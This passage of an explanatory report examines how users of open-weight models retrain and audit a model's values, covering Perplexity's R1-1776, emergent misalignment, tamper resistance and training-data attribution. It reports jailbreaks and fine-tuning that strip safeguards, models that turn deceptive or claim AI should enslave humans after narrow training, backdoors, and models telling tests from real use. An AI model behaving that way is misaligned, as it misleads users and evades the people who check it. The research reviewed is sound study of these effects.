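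Every method worked least well for people who put power, status or achievement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect these priorities conflict with the model's cautious and considerate defaults. If so, Meta's choices still limited what other people could do with the model.

Maiya and colleagues made more thorough changes to finished assistants from Meta, Alibaba and Google, with four to eight billion parameters. They defined 11 characters, including a loving one, one that puts the flourishing of humanity first and a malicious one. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each character. For DPO, they used another open-weight model's in-character answers to questions as the preferred answers and the assistant's own ordinary answers as the rejected ones. This pairing provides the contrast that Bhatia and colleagues found missing from the standard datasets. They then had the newly trained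 assistant write 12,000 descriptions of itself and conversations with itself, and fine-tuned it on those.

To measure the result, they repeatedly told each assistant to choose one of two traits and adopt it without saying which, and a judge model inferred its choice. This gave a ranking of about 150 traits for each assistant. The average correlation between the three assistants' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training for the loving character. Three companies had made these assistants with different private data, and outsiders gave them much the same character without seeing that data.

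The trained assistants also wrote more coherently than steered ones in 78% of comparisons for Llama, 94% for Qwen and 82% for Gemma, as rated by a judge model.

Maiya and colleagues report that only the malicious character noticeably reduced general ability, but their figures show that the flourishing and loving characters lowered Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The score fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing character and 47.4% with the loving one, and both drops are several times the standard error. The same two characters raised Qwen's score on a test of common-sense reasoning from 59.5% to about 70%. A user who changes a model's character should rerun the tests they care about, even those that seem unrelated to the change.

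The library could follow this recipe with a statement such as "I explain the best arguments on each side before anything else." Maiya and colleagues published their code and training data, which the library could build on. But they did not try to make a model politically even-handed, so the library would have to compare its model's stance scores before and after training.

Users can also fine-tune an open-weight model to remove the refusals its developer trained into it, as OpenAI's *gpt-oss* acknowledges. Stephen Casper of MIT found roughly 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had tuned to lack safeguards, according to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*.

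### Starting again from the base model

Users who have the base weights as well as the final ones can discard all of the developer's post-training and do it again.

Ai2 did this when it built Tulu-3 on Meta's Llama 3.1. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, describe how they took the base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and put them through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with answers that a computer could check. They published the code as well as the data. On Ai2's own set of tests, the results were slightly better than Meta's finished assistants:

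| Size of model | Ai2's version | Meta's version |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 65.1 | 62.9 |
| 70 billion | 76.2 | 74.1 |
| 405 billion | 80.7 | 79.0 |

Lambert and colleagues didn't have Meta's pretraining or post-training data, but they had the staff and computers of a research institute, which most users of open weights lack.

Base weights let users remove an influence on a model's values without finding it first. Fine-tuning the library's assistant on immigration might leave the contractor's slant on policing and welfare in place. Starting from the base model instead removes the influence of everything the contractor wrote, including answers on subjects the library never thought to check.

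The new post-training brings its own values. Ai2 replaced Meta's choices with its own, including training that makes Tulu-3 decline to describe a dream. A library that used WildChat or Alpaca instead of writing all its own examples would take on the stances in those datasets.

A user who had the developer's withheld training examples could try to filter out the ones they didn't like, but that may not be enough. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that removing fine-tuning examples that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. The withheld examples are therefore somewhat less valuable to users than they seem.

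Starting again from the base model can also mean losing useful skills. *Intern-S1* (2025) compared fine-tuning a small base model with fine-tuning its finished version. The results were similar except in programming, where the finished version did better, probably because its post-training had taught it something new. The loss could be much greater for a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, because few users could repeat its reinforcement learning. For most users, the realistic choice is to keep Moonshot's post-training and adjust the result.

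Base weights are fairly easy to find for smaller models. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared base and finished versions from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo and Apertus families. OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5 also come with a checkpoint from the end of each stage of post-training, so someone who liked the results of fine-tuning but not of preference training could go back to the checkpoint between them. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* reported that the researcher Jack Morris reworked the finished model to behave more like a base model. The reworked model is not the same as the original base, however.

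Even a genuine base model may contain some of what the user hoped to avoid, because developers often add examples of instructions and answers towards the end of pretraining. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, the American company published two base versions of its 400-billion-parameter model. One was trained on the full 17 trillion tokens of pretraining data. The other, TrueBase, is a checkpoint taken at 10 trillion tokens, before the model was trained on any instruction data. Arcee AI describes TrueBase as free of "pre-baked alignment". Most developers release only one base model, and without a list of its training data, users can't tell how much assistant behaviour it has already learned.

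## Do such changes last, and do they stay confined?

Even if the library's retrained assistant gives balanced answers about immigration when staff test it, they need to know whether it will still do so after somebody compresses it or trains it again, and whether the retraining also changed its answers about policing. Perplexity's attempt to remove the censorship from DeepSeek-R1 shows that a change can pass its developer's tests and still fail in use.

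### How R1's censorship came back

R1's political censorship was in its weights, so people who downloaded the model got it too. Perplexity announced a retrained version, R1-1776, on 18 February 2025, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release*. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* quotes the company's account of its method. Human experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors. Perplexity used the list to build a multilingual classifier for these topics, then ran it on questions that users had agreed to let the company train on. This produced 40,000 prompts for the retraining.

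Perplexity then tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human annotators and AI judges to look for evasive or sanitised answers. The model card, *R1 1776*, describes the model as "unbiased, accurate, and factual" and reports that it matched the original in mathematics and reasoning. Most users could not test a model this carefully.

However, the 70-billion-parameter copy that Rager and colleagues tested, which was rounded to 8 bits, still refused ten groups of topics. When they asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit copy described the protests and the crackdown, while the 8-bit copy skipped its usual reasoning and replied that it could not answer. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's API was running the 8-bit copy, although the company had evaluated the 16-bit one during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April, seven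 weeks after the announcement.

Rager and colleagues did not establish why rounding had this effect. Retraining may have changed many of the weights by less than a rounding step. Suppose a weight was 0.500 in the censored model and 0.503 in the retrained one. If the smaller format can store only 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, both become 0.50, and the change is lost.

DeepSeek's censorship was also easy to get around. Naseh and colleagues developed a jailbreak for downloaded copies of R1 that bypassed the censorship in about 98% of cases. Neither DeepSeek's training nor Perplexity's seems to have changed the model very deeply.

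### Why a model might drift back

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) argues that fine-tuning is fragile because it uses so much less data than pretraining. The argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a text probability p, a computer can use the model to store that text in about −log₂ p bits, so a text with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a text with probability 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict its data is therefore equivalent to training it to compress that data. A model with limited capacity can't compress everything perfectly, and it saves more bits overall by fitting the large pretraining dataset than by fitting the small fine-tuning dataset.

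Ji and colleagues then work out what happens when somebody trains the model on a little new data. In simplified form, their result is

|Dᵢ| × Δᵢ ≈ the same constant for every earlier dataset

where |Dᵢ| is the size of an earlier dataset and Δᵢ is how much worse the model fits it after the new training. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the fine-tuning data, the new training damages the model's fit to the fine-tuning data about 1,000 times as much. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further when somebody pulls.

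The proof assumes the model learned all the datasets together. In practice, fine-tuning comes last, which may give the fine-tuning data more influence than its size alone would. The proof also assumes the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

Their experiments give the idea some support. They trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safety training started out safest, but their safety declined fastest before levelling off. The same thing happened when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to seven billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining.

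In another test, the researchers saved three copies of a model at different points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones and vice versa. Training later copies to imitate earlier ones gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, but the difference ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. This is weaker evidence, because earlier copies may write more predictable text.

The theory also doesn't quite fit R1-1776. Ji and colleagues describe models returning to behavior learned in pretraining, but R1-1776 returned to scripted refusals that DeepSeek probably taught the model after pretraining.

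Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a broader account. They found that bad behaviour is unstable too. When they trained models to misbehave and then trained them on harmless answers, the misbehaviour mostly disappeared within a few steps. Their theory predicts that a new behaviour is harder to keep if the model expresses it in only a few ways. In the simplest case, the pull on the new behaviour is

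R = −s Σaᵢ² + (1 − s) Σbᵢ²

Here s is the probability that the model gives the desired kind of answer. The aᵢ are the probabilities of each possible next token in desired answers, and the bᵢ are the corresponding probabilities in undesired answers. When R is negative, the model is pulled away from the new behaviour.

Suppose the library's assistant gives a balanced answer 90% of the time, and its slanted answers begin with one of four equally likely words. If every balanced answer begins with the same word, R is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.25 = −0.875. If the balanced answers also begin with one of four equally likely words, R is −0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.25 = −0.2, so the pull is less than a quarter as strong.

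To test the prediction, Huang, Chen and Dong trained models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a fixed template to a wide mix of styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when the later training used Alpaca, a dataset unrelated to safety. The library should therefore write its balanced answers in many different styles, and expect that training the assistant to write better emails could gradually undo the change.

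They also found that a model can keep traces of earlier training that no longer show in its behaviour. They trained models in one direction, reversed the training until their scores were close to where they had started, then repeated the original training. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. If the library corrects a lean in its assistant and later trains it on newspaper columns with the same lean, the lean could return faster than it would develop in a model that never had it.

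These experiments used models with two to eight billion parameters and fairly short training runs. Huang, Chen and Dong say it is unclear whether their theory holds at industrial scale. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that some later training examples cause more reversion than others, especially those whose answers differ most from what the model would have generated. A user could look for such examples before the next round of training.

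### When a narrow change spreads

Fine-tuning can also change a model's answers on subjects that the training examples never mention. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026; first released in February 2025) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But its answers to ordinary questions also included praise for Nazi ideology, illegal advice and the claim that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

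Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for educational purposes. Since the code was identical, Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the assistant's apparent intent. An assistant that secretly gives people dangerous code seems malicious, and the model may learn to act like that kind of assistant in general.

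The 20% figure probably overstates how often the model misbehaves. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues selected the eight questions because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code and found a consistent effect in only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

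This might suggest that people who use smaller models have little to worry about, but Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found large effects in much smaller ones. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets, most of them worse for the models than insecure code, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

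Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If discriminatory answers rise from 20% to 36%, for example, Δ is 0.16/0.80, or 0.2. These are the averages for five of the models:

| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Discrimination | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.698 | 0.438 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.333 | 0.127 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
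| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.000 |

Model size was a poor predictor of how much a model changed. The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least. Gemma-4-31B still became much more deceptive, which its low overall score doesn't show. Domingues and colleagues suspect that Qwen3.8-27B was so stable because their LoRA training left parts of its unusual architecture untouched. Some of Ministral's score may come from lost ability, since it also did worse on general tests. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so another run could give somewhat different figures.

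A library trying to make its assistant even-handed wouldn't train it on insecure code or harmful advice, so the most relevant evidence comes from Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat's *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. The answers were factually defensible and written in dry academic prose. One version leaned right, one leaned left and one was balanced.

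The right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning ones moved it to the left. Even its answers about holidays and food shifted, though its answers to questions with no political associations, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. The models' accuracy on a mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original's, so a user who checked only for lost ability would have missed the political shift. The effect also appeared in Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google.

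When Graham and colleagues asked each model what it thought about particular groups of people, 28% of the right-leaning model's answers contained extreme views, compared with none of the original model's. On separate prompts designed to draw out far-left views, the right-leaning model's extremity score rose from 0.11 to 0.31. Part of the change therefore seems to be a greater tendency to go along with extreme prompts of any kind, rather than a coherent ideology.

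The library should be most concerned about the balanced version, which also ended up to the right of the original GPT-4.1 on other subjects. If the library trains its assistant on balanced answers about immigration, the assistant's answers about policing and welfare could shift too. That could be an improvement if the same contractor had slanted the answers on all three subjects, but the library would have to check.

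Graham and colleagues also found that the effect was weaker when they rewrote the training answers in the usual tone of a chatbot. When they put five training examples in the original model's prompt, its answers shifted in the same direction as after fine-tuning, but less far. The library could use such a prompt to preview the shift before it trains anything.

### Limiting the spread

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and looked for the last one with no significant misalignment. In the seven training runs that had produced misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task by that checkpoint. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, had learned at least 93% after eight of 40 steps.

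Other results are less encouraging about early stopping. When Betley and colleagues followed a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model through training, its coding performance kept improving after misalignment had begun to appear, and they doubt that early stopping is enough. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found none that clearly gave better behaviour for the same training loss. Schreiber and Goldstein's test can also miss slight misalignment in a checkpoint, because the difference may not be statistically significant. Their early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version under adversarial prompts. Early stopping takes little effort to try, but it isn't reliable enough to use alone.

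People who have the weights can also intervene in the model's activations. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing a small set of directions from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero and made the answers more coherent. Steering a model after fine-tuning seems to work less well. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised a Llama model's share of misaligned answers to 40.7%, and steering it towards honesty reduced this to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. API customers usually can't do either. But these directions relate to general misconduct or honesty, and a user trying to prevent an unwanted shift on policing would probably have to find a different one.

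### Weights that resist retraining

Developers sometimes want a model's values to be hard to change, for example so that it keeps refusing to help people build weapons, but this is currently difficult to achieve. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing.

Some researchers are trying to make a model's weights resistant to tampering. One approach is to simulate harmful fine-tuning while training the model, and adjust the weights so that it makes little progress. Such defences have had limited success so far. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) reports that they erode as an attacker continues training. *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, and describes a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation in the field, because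 researchers choose different attacks and measures of success. A developer's claim that a model resists tampering may therefore mean only that it resisted the attacks the developer tried.

If the resistance worked, it would raise a problem that Richard Stallman's free-software movement calls "tivoization", after the TiVo, a digital video recorder that ran the Linux kernel. The company published its version of the kernel's source code, as the licence required, but the recorder checked for the company's digital signature and wouldn't run versions that its owner had modified. Version 3 of the GNU General Public License, from 2007, requires makers of consumer devices to give owners what they need to install modified versions. Linus Torvalds, who created the kernel, thought a software licence shouldn't dictate how companies design hardware, and kept Linux under version 2.

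The licence makes an exception for software that not even the manufacturer can replace, such as a program in read-only memory. Resistant weights wouldn't usually resemble that case, because the developer could keep a checkpoint from before it added the resistance. The developer could then still change the model's values when users could not, much as TiVo could still update its recorders. However, TiVo's lock was in the device, and the modified software would have run on other hardware. The lock in resistant weights is part of the model, so an altered copy will run on any computer, but the alterations won't have the effect the user wanted.

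The safety argument for limiting users' control is that altered models can harm people who never chose to use them. Toh and Jain point out that a developer who hosts a model can monitor how people use it, cut off abusers and repair its safeguards. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy, and testing the original model gives little information about the versions others make from it. Toh and Jain acknowledge that open weights allow private use, independent audits and adaptation to neglected languages. They would keep weights open for less capable models but not allow public downloads of the most capable ones. Weights that reliably resisted harmful changes would be a less restrictive solution, since people could still download and run the model.

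Free-software supporters reply that freedom 0 lets people run a program for any purpose, and that the law should punish harmful acts rather than let developers decide what everyone's software may do. The Free Software Foundation opposes licences that forbid harmful uses for similar reasons. The case of R1 supports their argument. If DeepSeek had known how to make its weights resist retraining, it could have protected the censorship as easily as any safeguard, and Perplexity could not have removed it.

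The safety case for preventing users from changing a model seems strong for a few dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, but much weaker for a stance on immigration. A library that changes this stance affects its own readers, whereas a developer that locks it affects everyone who uses the model. Ideally, developers would lock only the dangerous abilities, but emergent misalignment shows that behaviours with no obvious connection can change together, so a lock on weapons-related abilities might also make a political lean harder to correct. Leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining data may avoid some of this problem.

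### What to test after a change

After fine-tuning its assistant on immigration, the library should put the same questions to the original and to the exact version it plans to offer, in every language its readers use. Domingues and colleagues also trained a second copy of nearly every model as a control, using the same questions but harmless answers. The library could train a spare copy on its immigration questions with the original assistant's answers. If both fine-tuned versions change their answers about policing, the cause is probably the fine-tuning process rather than the balanced answers.

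The test should cover subjects that were not in the training examples, such as policing and welfare, with a separate score for each. Domingues and colleagues used about 400 questions per behaviour and considered fewer than 100 too few for a reliable result. They also found that among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour, so one overall score isn't enough. The library should also check general ability and coherence, since a confused answer can look like a change in values.

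Some of the questions should have the same format as the training examples, because Betley and colleagues found more misalignment when they asked questions that way. If the library trained its assistant on letters from residents, it should also test the assistant with letters about policing. Other questions should resemble ordinary requests, because Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

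The library could check whether the change is likely to last by briefly training a spare copy on ordinary instructions unrelated to immigration, then testing it again. It should also repeat the tests after every real update. With the weights, the library can make as many copies as it needs, and none of these tests require the developer's training data.

They could still miss a backdoor. Betley and colleagues showed that narrow fine-tuning can create one. The library can search its own few hundred examples for an unusual word that always comes with the same kind of answer, but it can't search the developer's training data.

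## What would the training data tell users about where a model's values came from?

If the library knew where its assistant's slant on immigration came from, it could look up what else came from the same source and would have much less to test after retraining. Weights alone help less with understanding where a value came from than with any other part of control.

Someone with the training data can count how many documents take each side of an issue, or try to trace a particular answer to specific documents. Showing that those documents caused the answer is much harder.

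### Counting political documents

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) probably has the most thorough count of political text in training data. Its 2026 revision covers three models with public pretraining data: Ai2's OLMo 3 7B, EleutherAI's Pythia 12B, and Falcon 2 11B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The researchers picked models whose named datasets don't overlap, to avoid counting the same documents three times.

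The datasets are too large to classify in full, so the researchers drew 500,000 random documents from Dolma 3, OLMo 3's main pretraining dataset, and 200,000 from each of the others, except for the preference data, which they processed whole. They excluded collections of code and mathematics, as well as text that wasn't in English. Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral label covered both non-political texts, such as recipes, and political texts that take no clear side. At about 100,000 documents a day on one high-end chip, the labelling took at least two weeks of computing.

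| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
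| Dolci SFT | OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Dolci DPO | OLMo 3, preference optimisation | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. The post-training data contains less political text than the pretraining data, but its political text is more one-sided. The true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may be higher, because on a test set of news articles the classifier recognised 75% of right-leaning articles but only 59% of left-leaning ones.

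Ceron and colleagues also checked the pretraining data by news outlet. In the three datasets that recorded web addresses, left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the documents from outlets with a known lean. But 74 of the 94 popular American outlets on their list (79%) count as left-leaning, so the datasets may lean left largely because the most visited news sites do.

For the library, these overall ratios could be quite misleading. The researchers used another model, GPT-5.4 mini, to label whether documents supported or opposed each of eight policies, including a restrictive migration policy. They scored a dataset's stance as

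(S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents in support and O the number opposed. In the RefinedWeb sample, 234 documents supported restrictive migration and 280 opposed it, which gives a score of −46/514, or −0.09. The Pile had 459 in support and 533 opposed, for a score of −0.07. Both datasets have more than two left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, yet on migration they are close to balanced. Left-leaning documents more often concerned subjects like minority rights and renewable energy, while right-leaning ones more often concerned subjects like taxation and gun laws.

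The fine-tuning data for the earlier OLMo 2 was much less balanced. In a sample of about 193,000 examples, 17 supported restrictive migration and 87 opposed it, for a score of −0.67. One person could read all 104 in a day or two and see whether they share a source or repeat the same argument, which users can't do when a developer publishes only the weights.

### From a correlation to a cause

To compare the data with the models, Ceron and colleagues used 239 policy statements from seven European countries' voting advice applications, websites that help people find the party closest to their views. One statement was about making childcare free for at least three days a week. The researchers worded each statement six ways, paired each wording with 12 different instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for 2,160 answers per statement. They averaged the answers into a stance on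 each of the eight policies, from −1 for consistent opposition to +1 for consistent support.

They then measured how closely a model's eight stances followed those in its training data. The correlation averaged 0.88 across the six comparisons in the table and a seventh between the finished OLMo 3 assistant and the preference data. Every result was statistically significant except the one for Pythia, which gave many invalid answers.

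Ceron and colleagues say clearly that this is only an association, and there are good reasons for their caution, even though it looks like strong evidence that models get their politics from their data.

One is that supporting the policy is the left-wing position on four of the eight policies, such as expanding the welfare state, and the right-wing position on the other four, such as restricting migration. A dataset that leans left by the same amount on everything might score +0.5 on the first four and −0.5 on the rest, while a model with a slight left lean on everything might score +0.1 and −0.1. The correlation between them would be 1, even though the model hasn't followed the data on any particular issue. Much of the 0.88 could therefore mean only that the models and the datasets both lean left.

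Some results on particular issues suggest a closer link between the training data and the models' stances. The stance on law and order is the weakest in most of the datasets and most of the models. But on migration, Pythia was the only model that slightly favoured restriction, even though its training documents leaned slightly the other way.

The study also can't show that each model took its stances from its own data, because the datasets are too similar. The average correlation between the stances of any two pretraining datasets is 0.96. OLMo 3's base model has a correlation of 0.92 with Dolma 3, which has a correlation of 0.96 with RefinedWeb. Given those two figures, OLMo 3's correlation with RefinedWeb must be at least about 0.76 and is most likely around 0.88. That is the same as the correlation for Falcon 2, which actually trained on RefinedWeb.

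The labels add some further doubt. In a check against 200 documents labelled by people, GPT-5.4 mini's labels had a precision of 86% for migration but only 69% for law and order. A labelling model may also have its own political leanings. If it tends to read any mention of civil rights as support for them, the data will appear to share a view that language models often express.

An experiment could settle the question. Researchers would train several copies of a model from scratch with the same code, but for half of the copies they would replace many of the documents that oppose restrictive migration with neutral text from the same websites. If those copies favoured restriction more than the others did, by more than copies normally differ by chance, the documents were a cause. The other seven stances should change little; otherwise, the replacement has affected the model's politics in general.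 This experiment requires the training data and code as well as the weights.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, describe a similar ideal experiment but call it prohibitively expensive. They approximated it by further pretraining Meta's Llama 2 13B on Chinese text. They trained one version on newspaper articles scripted by the Chinese government, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched to the first set by topic and date, and a third on random Chinese web pages. They then gave each version ordinary post-training in English.

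The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese and compared its answers with those of a model without the extra pretraining. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. All three kinds of text had some effect, but the scripted articles had the most. This is convincing because the matched articles covered similar events under the same system of press control and still changed the model's answers less. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles denied that China is an autocracy when asked, while the version trained on random web pages agreed that it is.

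This is much better evidence of a cause than a correlation over eight issues, and the fine-tuning experiments of Bhatia and colleagues support the same conclusion for post-training data. However, Llama 2 had previously seen little Chinese text, and the new articles came at the end of pretraining. The same articles might have had less effect if they had been scattered among trillions of tokens. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but acknowledge that they don't know how closely their experiment resembles the way companies train commercial models.

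They also searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset of web pages. About 3.1 million of its 189 million Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with scripted articles or with articles from a state-approved news app. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, and the rest had spread to other parts of the web.

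That last figure matters for the dispute over what developers should publish. The Open Source AI Definition allows a developer to describe some of its data instead of releasing it, but a list of websites would have missed most of this state-written text. Someone could find it only by searching the documents. The share can be much larger in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, found that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

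### Tracing one answer to its documents

Counting can show which way a dataset leans, but the library may want to know why its assistant gave a particular answer. Data attribution methods try to find the training examples that led to it.

The simplest approach is to search the training data for the words in a model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that Ai2 built for this. The tool uses a suffix array, an index of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. A program can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes about 40 comparisons for a trillion tokens.

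*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how OLMoTrace matches a model's answer to its training data. The tool splits the answer into tokens and, starting from each word, finds the longest stretch that appears word for word in the data. It adjusts the ends so that no word is cut in half, then drops any stretch that lies inside a longer one. In the survey's example, a model described the singer Celine Dion, and one match was "Born on March 30, 1968, in". The user can then open the documents that contain the matching text.

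This works well for quotations and distinctive facts, but less well for arguments, which people can word in many ways. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens its ranking score was 30 to 45 percentage points below that of a competing method, because each new name interrupted the match. Similarly, an assistant trained on a thousand differently worded columns about immigrants and wages may not repeat a long phrase from any of them.

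A match also doesn't prove that a document had any effect. If the assistant writes that immigration "puts pressure on public services", thousands of training documents may contain those words, and the model might have written the same sentence even if any one of them had been left out.

Influence functions address this by estimating what would have happened if the training data had been slightly different. Suppose the developer had given one training document, z, a little more weight. Training would have ended with slightly different weights, and the model would have found a particular answer, q, slightly more or less probable. The influence of z on q is

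I(z, q) = ∇ℓ(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ℓ is the loss, and the gradients ∇ℓ(z) and ∇ℓ(q) list how the loss on each text changes with each of the model's weights. The Hessian, H, is a table of how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, reduces the influence of a document that would change weights the rest of the data tightly constrains. A positive score means training on z made q more likely.

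Imagine a model with two weights. The answer that puzzles the library has the gradient (2, 1). Document A has the gradient (1, 2) and document B has (2, 0). If we ignore H and just multiply the matching entries and add them up, both documents score 4:

- A: 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4
- B: 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4

Now suppose that the rest of the data holds the first weight four times as firmly as the second, so that H has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each product involving the first weight has to be divided by 4:

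- A: (2 × 1)/4 + 1 × 2 = 2.5
- B: (2 × 2)/4 + 1 × 0 = 1

Document A therefore contributed more to the answer. If the training set contained 1,000 equally weighted documents, removing A would raise the loss on the answer by about 2.5/1,000, making the answer about 0.25% less likely.

The first calculation, without H, is a common shortcut. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) used it on a model for teaching African languages and found that most fine-tuning examples had a positive influence on the held-out test examples. A positive score is therefore weak evidence that a document is responsible for a model's behavior, and investigators have to look at which documents score highest.

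Researchers have to approximate the exact formula for real models, because H would have 49 quintillion entries for a model with seven billion weights. The theory also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, but language models generally aren't trained that far. And a model's political lean on immigration may depend on a hundred thousand documents that each had a tiny influence. A list of the 20 most influential documents would then give the library a poor idea of the cause, even if every score were correct.

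Researchers have started to trace traits, as well as facts, to training data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) applies attribution to the training examples behind emergent misalignment, with the aim of strengthening or weakening the effect. *Concept Influence* (2026) uses interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to make attribution more accurate and less computationally demanding. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tries to trace harmful answers, backdoors and false knowledge to the examples that caused them. These papers mostly concern undesirable behaviour that researchers produced on purpose with a fairly small amount of data. A political lean picked up from the web at large is harder to trace, and for now the most convincing way to link such a stance to documents is to change the documents and train the model again, as Waight and colleagues did.

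### What checkpoints add

Checkpoints can show when a stance appeared, which rules out data the model hadn't yet been trained on as the original cause. If the library's assistant already leaned toward lower immigration before post-training began, the contractor's answers can't have created that leaning, though they may have strengthened it.

OLMo 3 was the only model in the study by Ceron and colleagues with public checkpoints and post-training data. Its stances pointed in the same direction at every stage, and the base model already had a statistically significant stance on six of the eight policies. The correlation between model and data was 0.91 for the base model, using late pretraining data, and 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. Ai2's post-training therefore seems to have strengthened leanings from pretraining rather than created them. However, this evidence comes from only one model,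 and base models often fail to answer the question, which can make their stances look weaker than they are.

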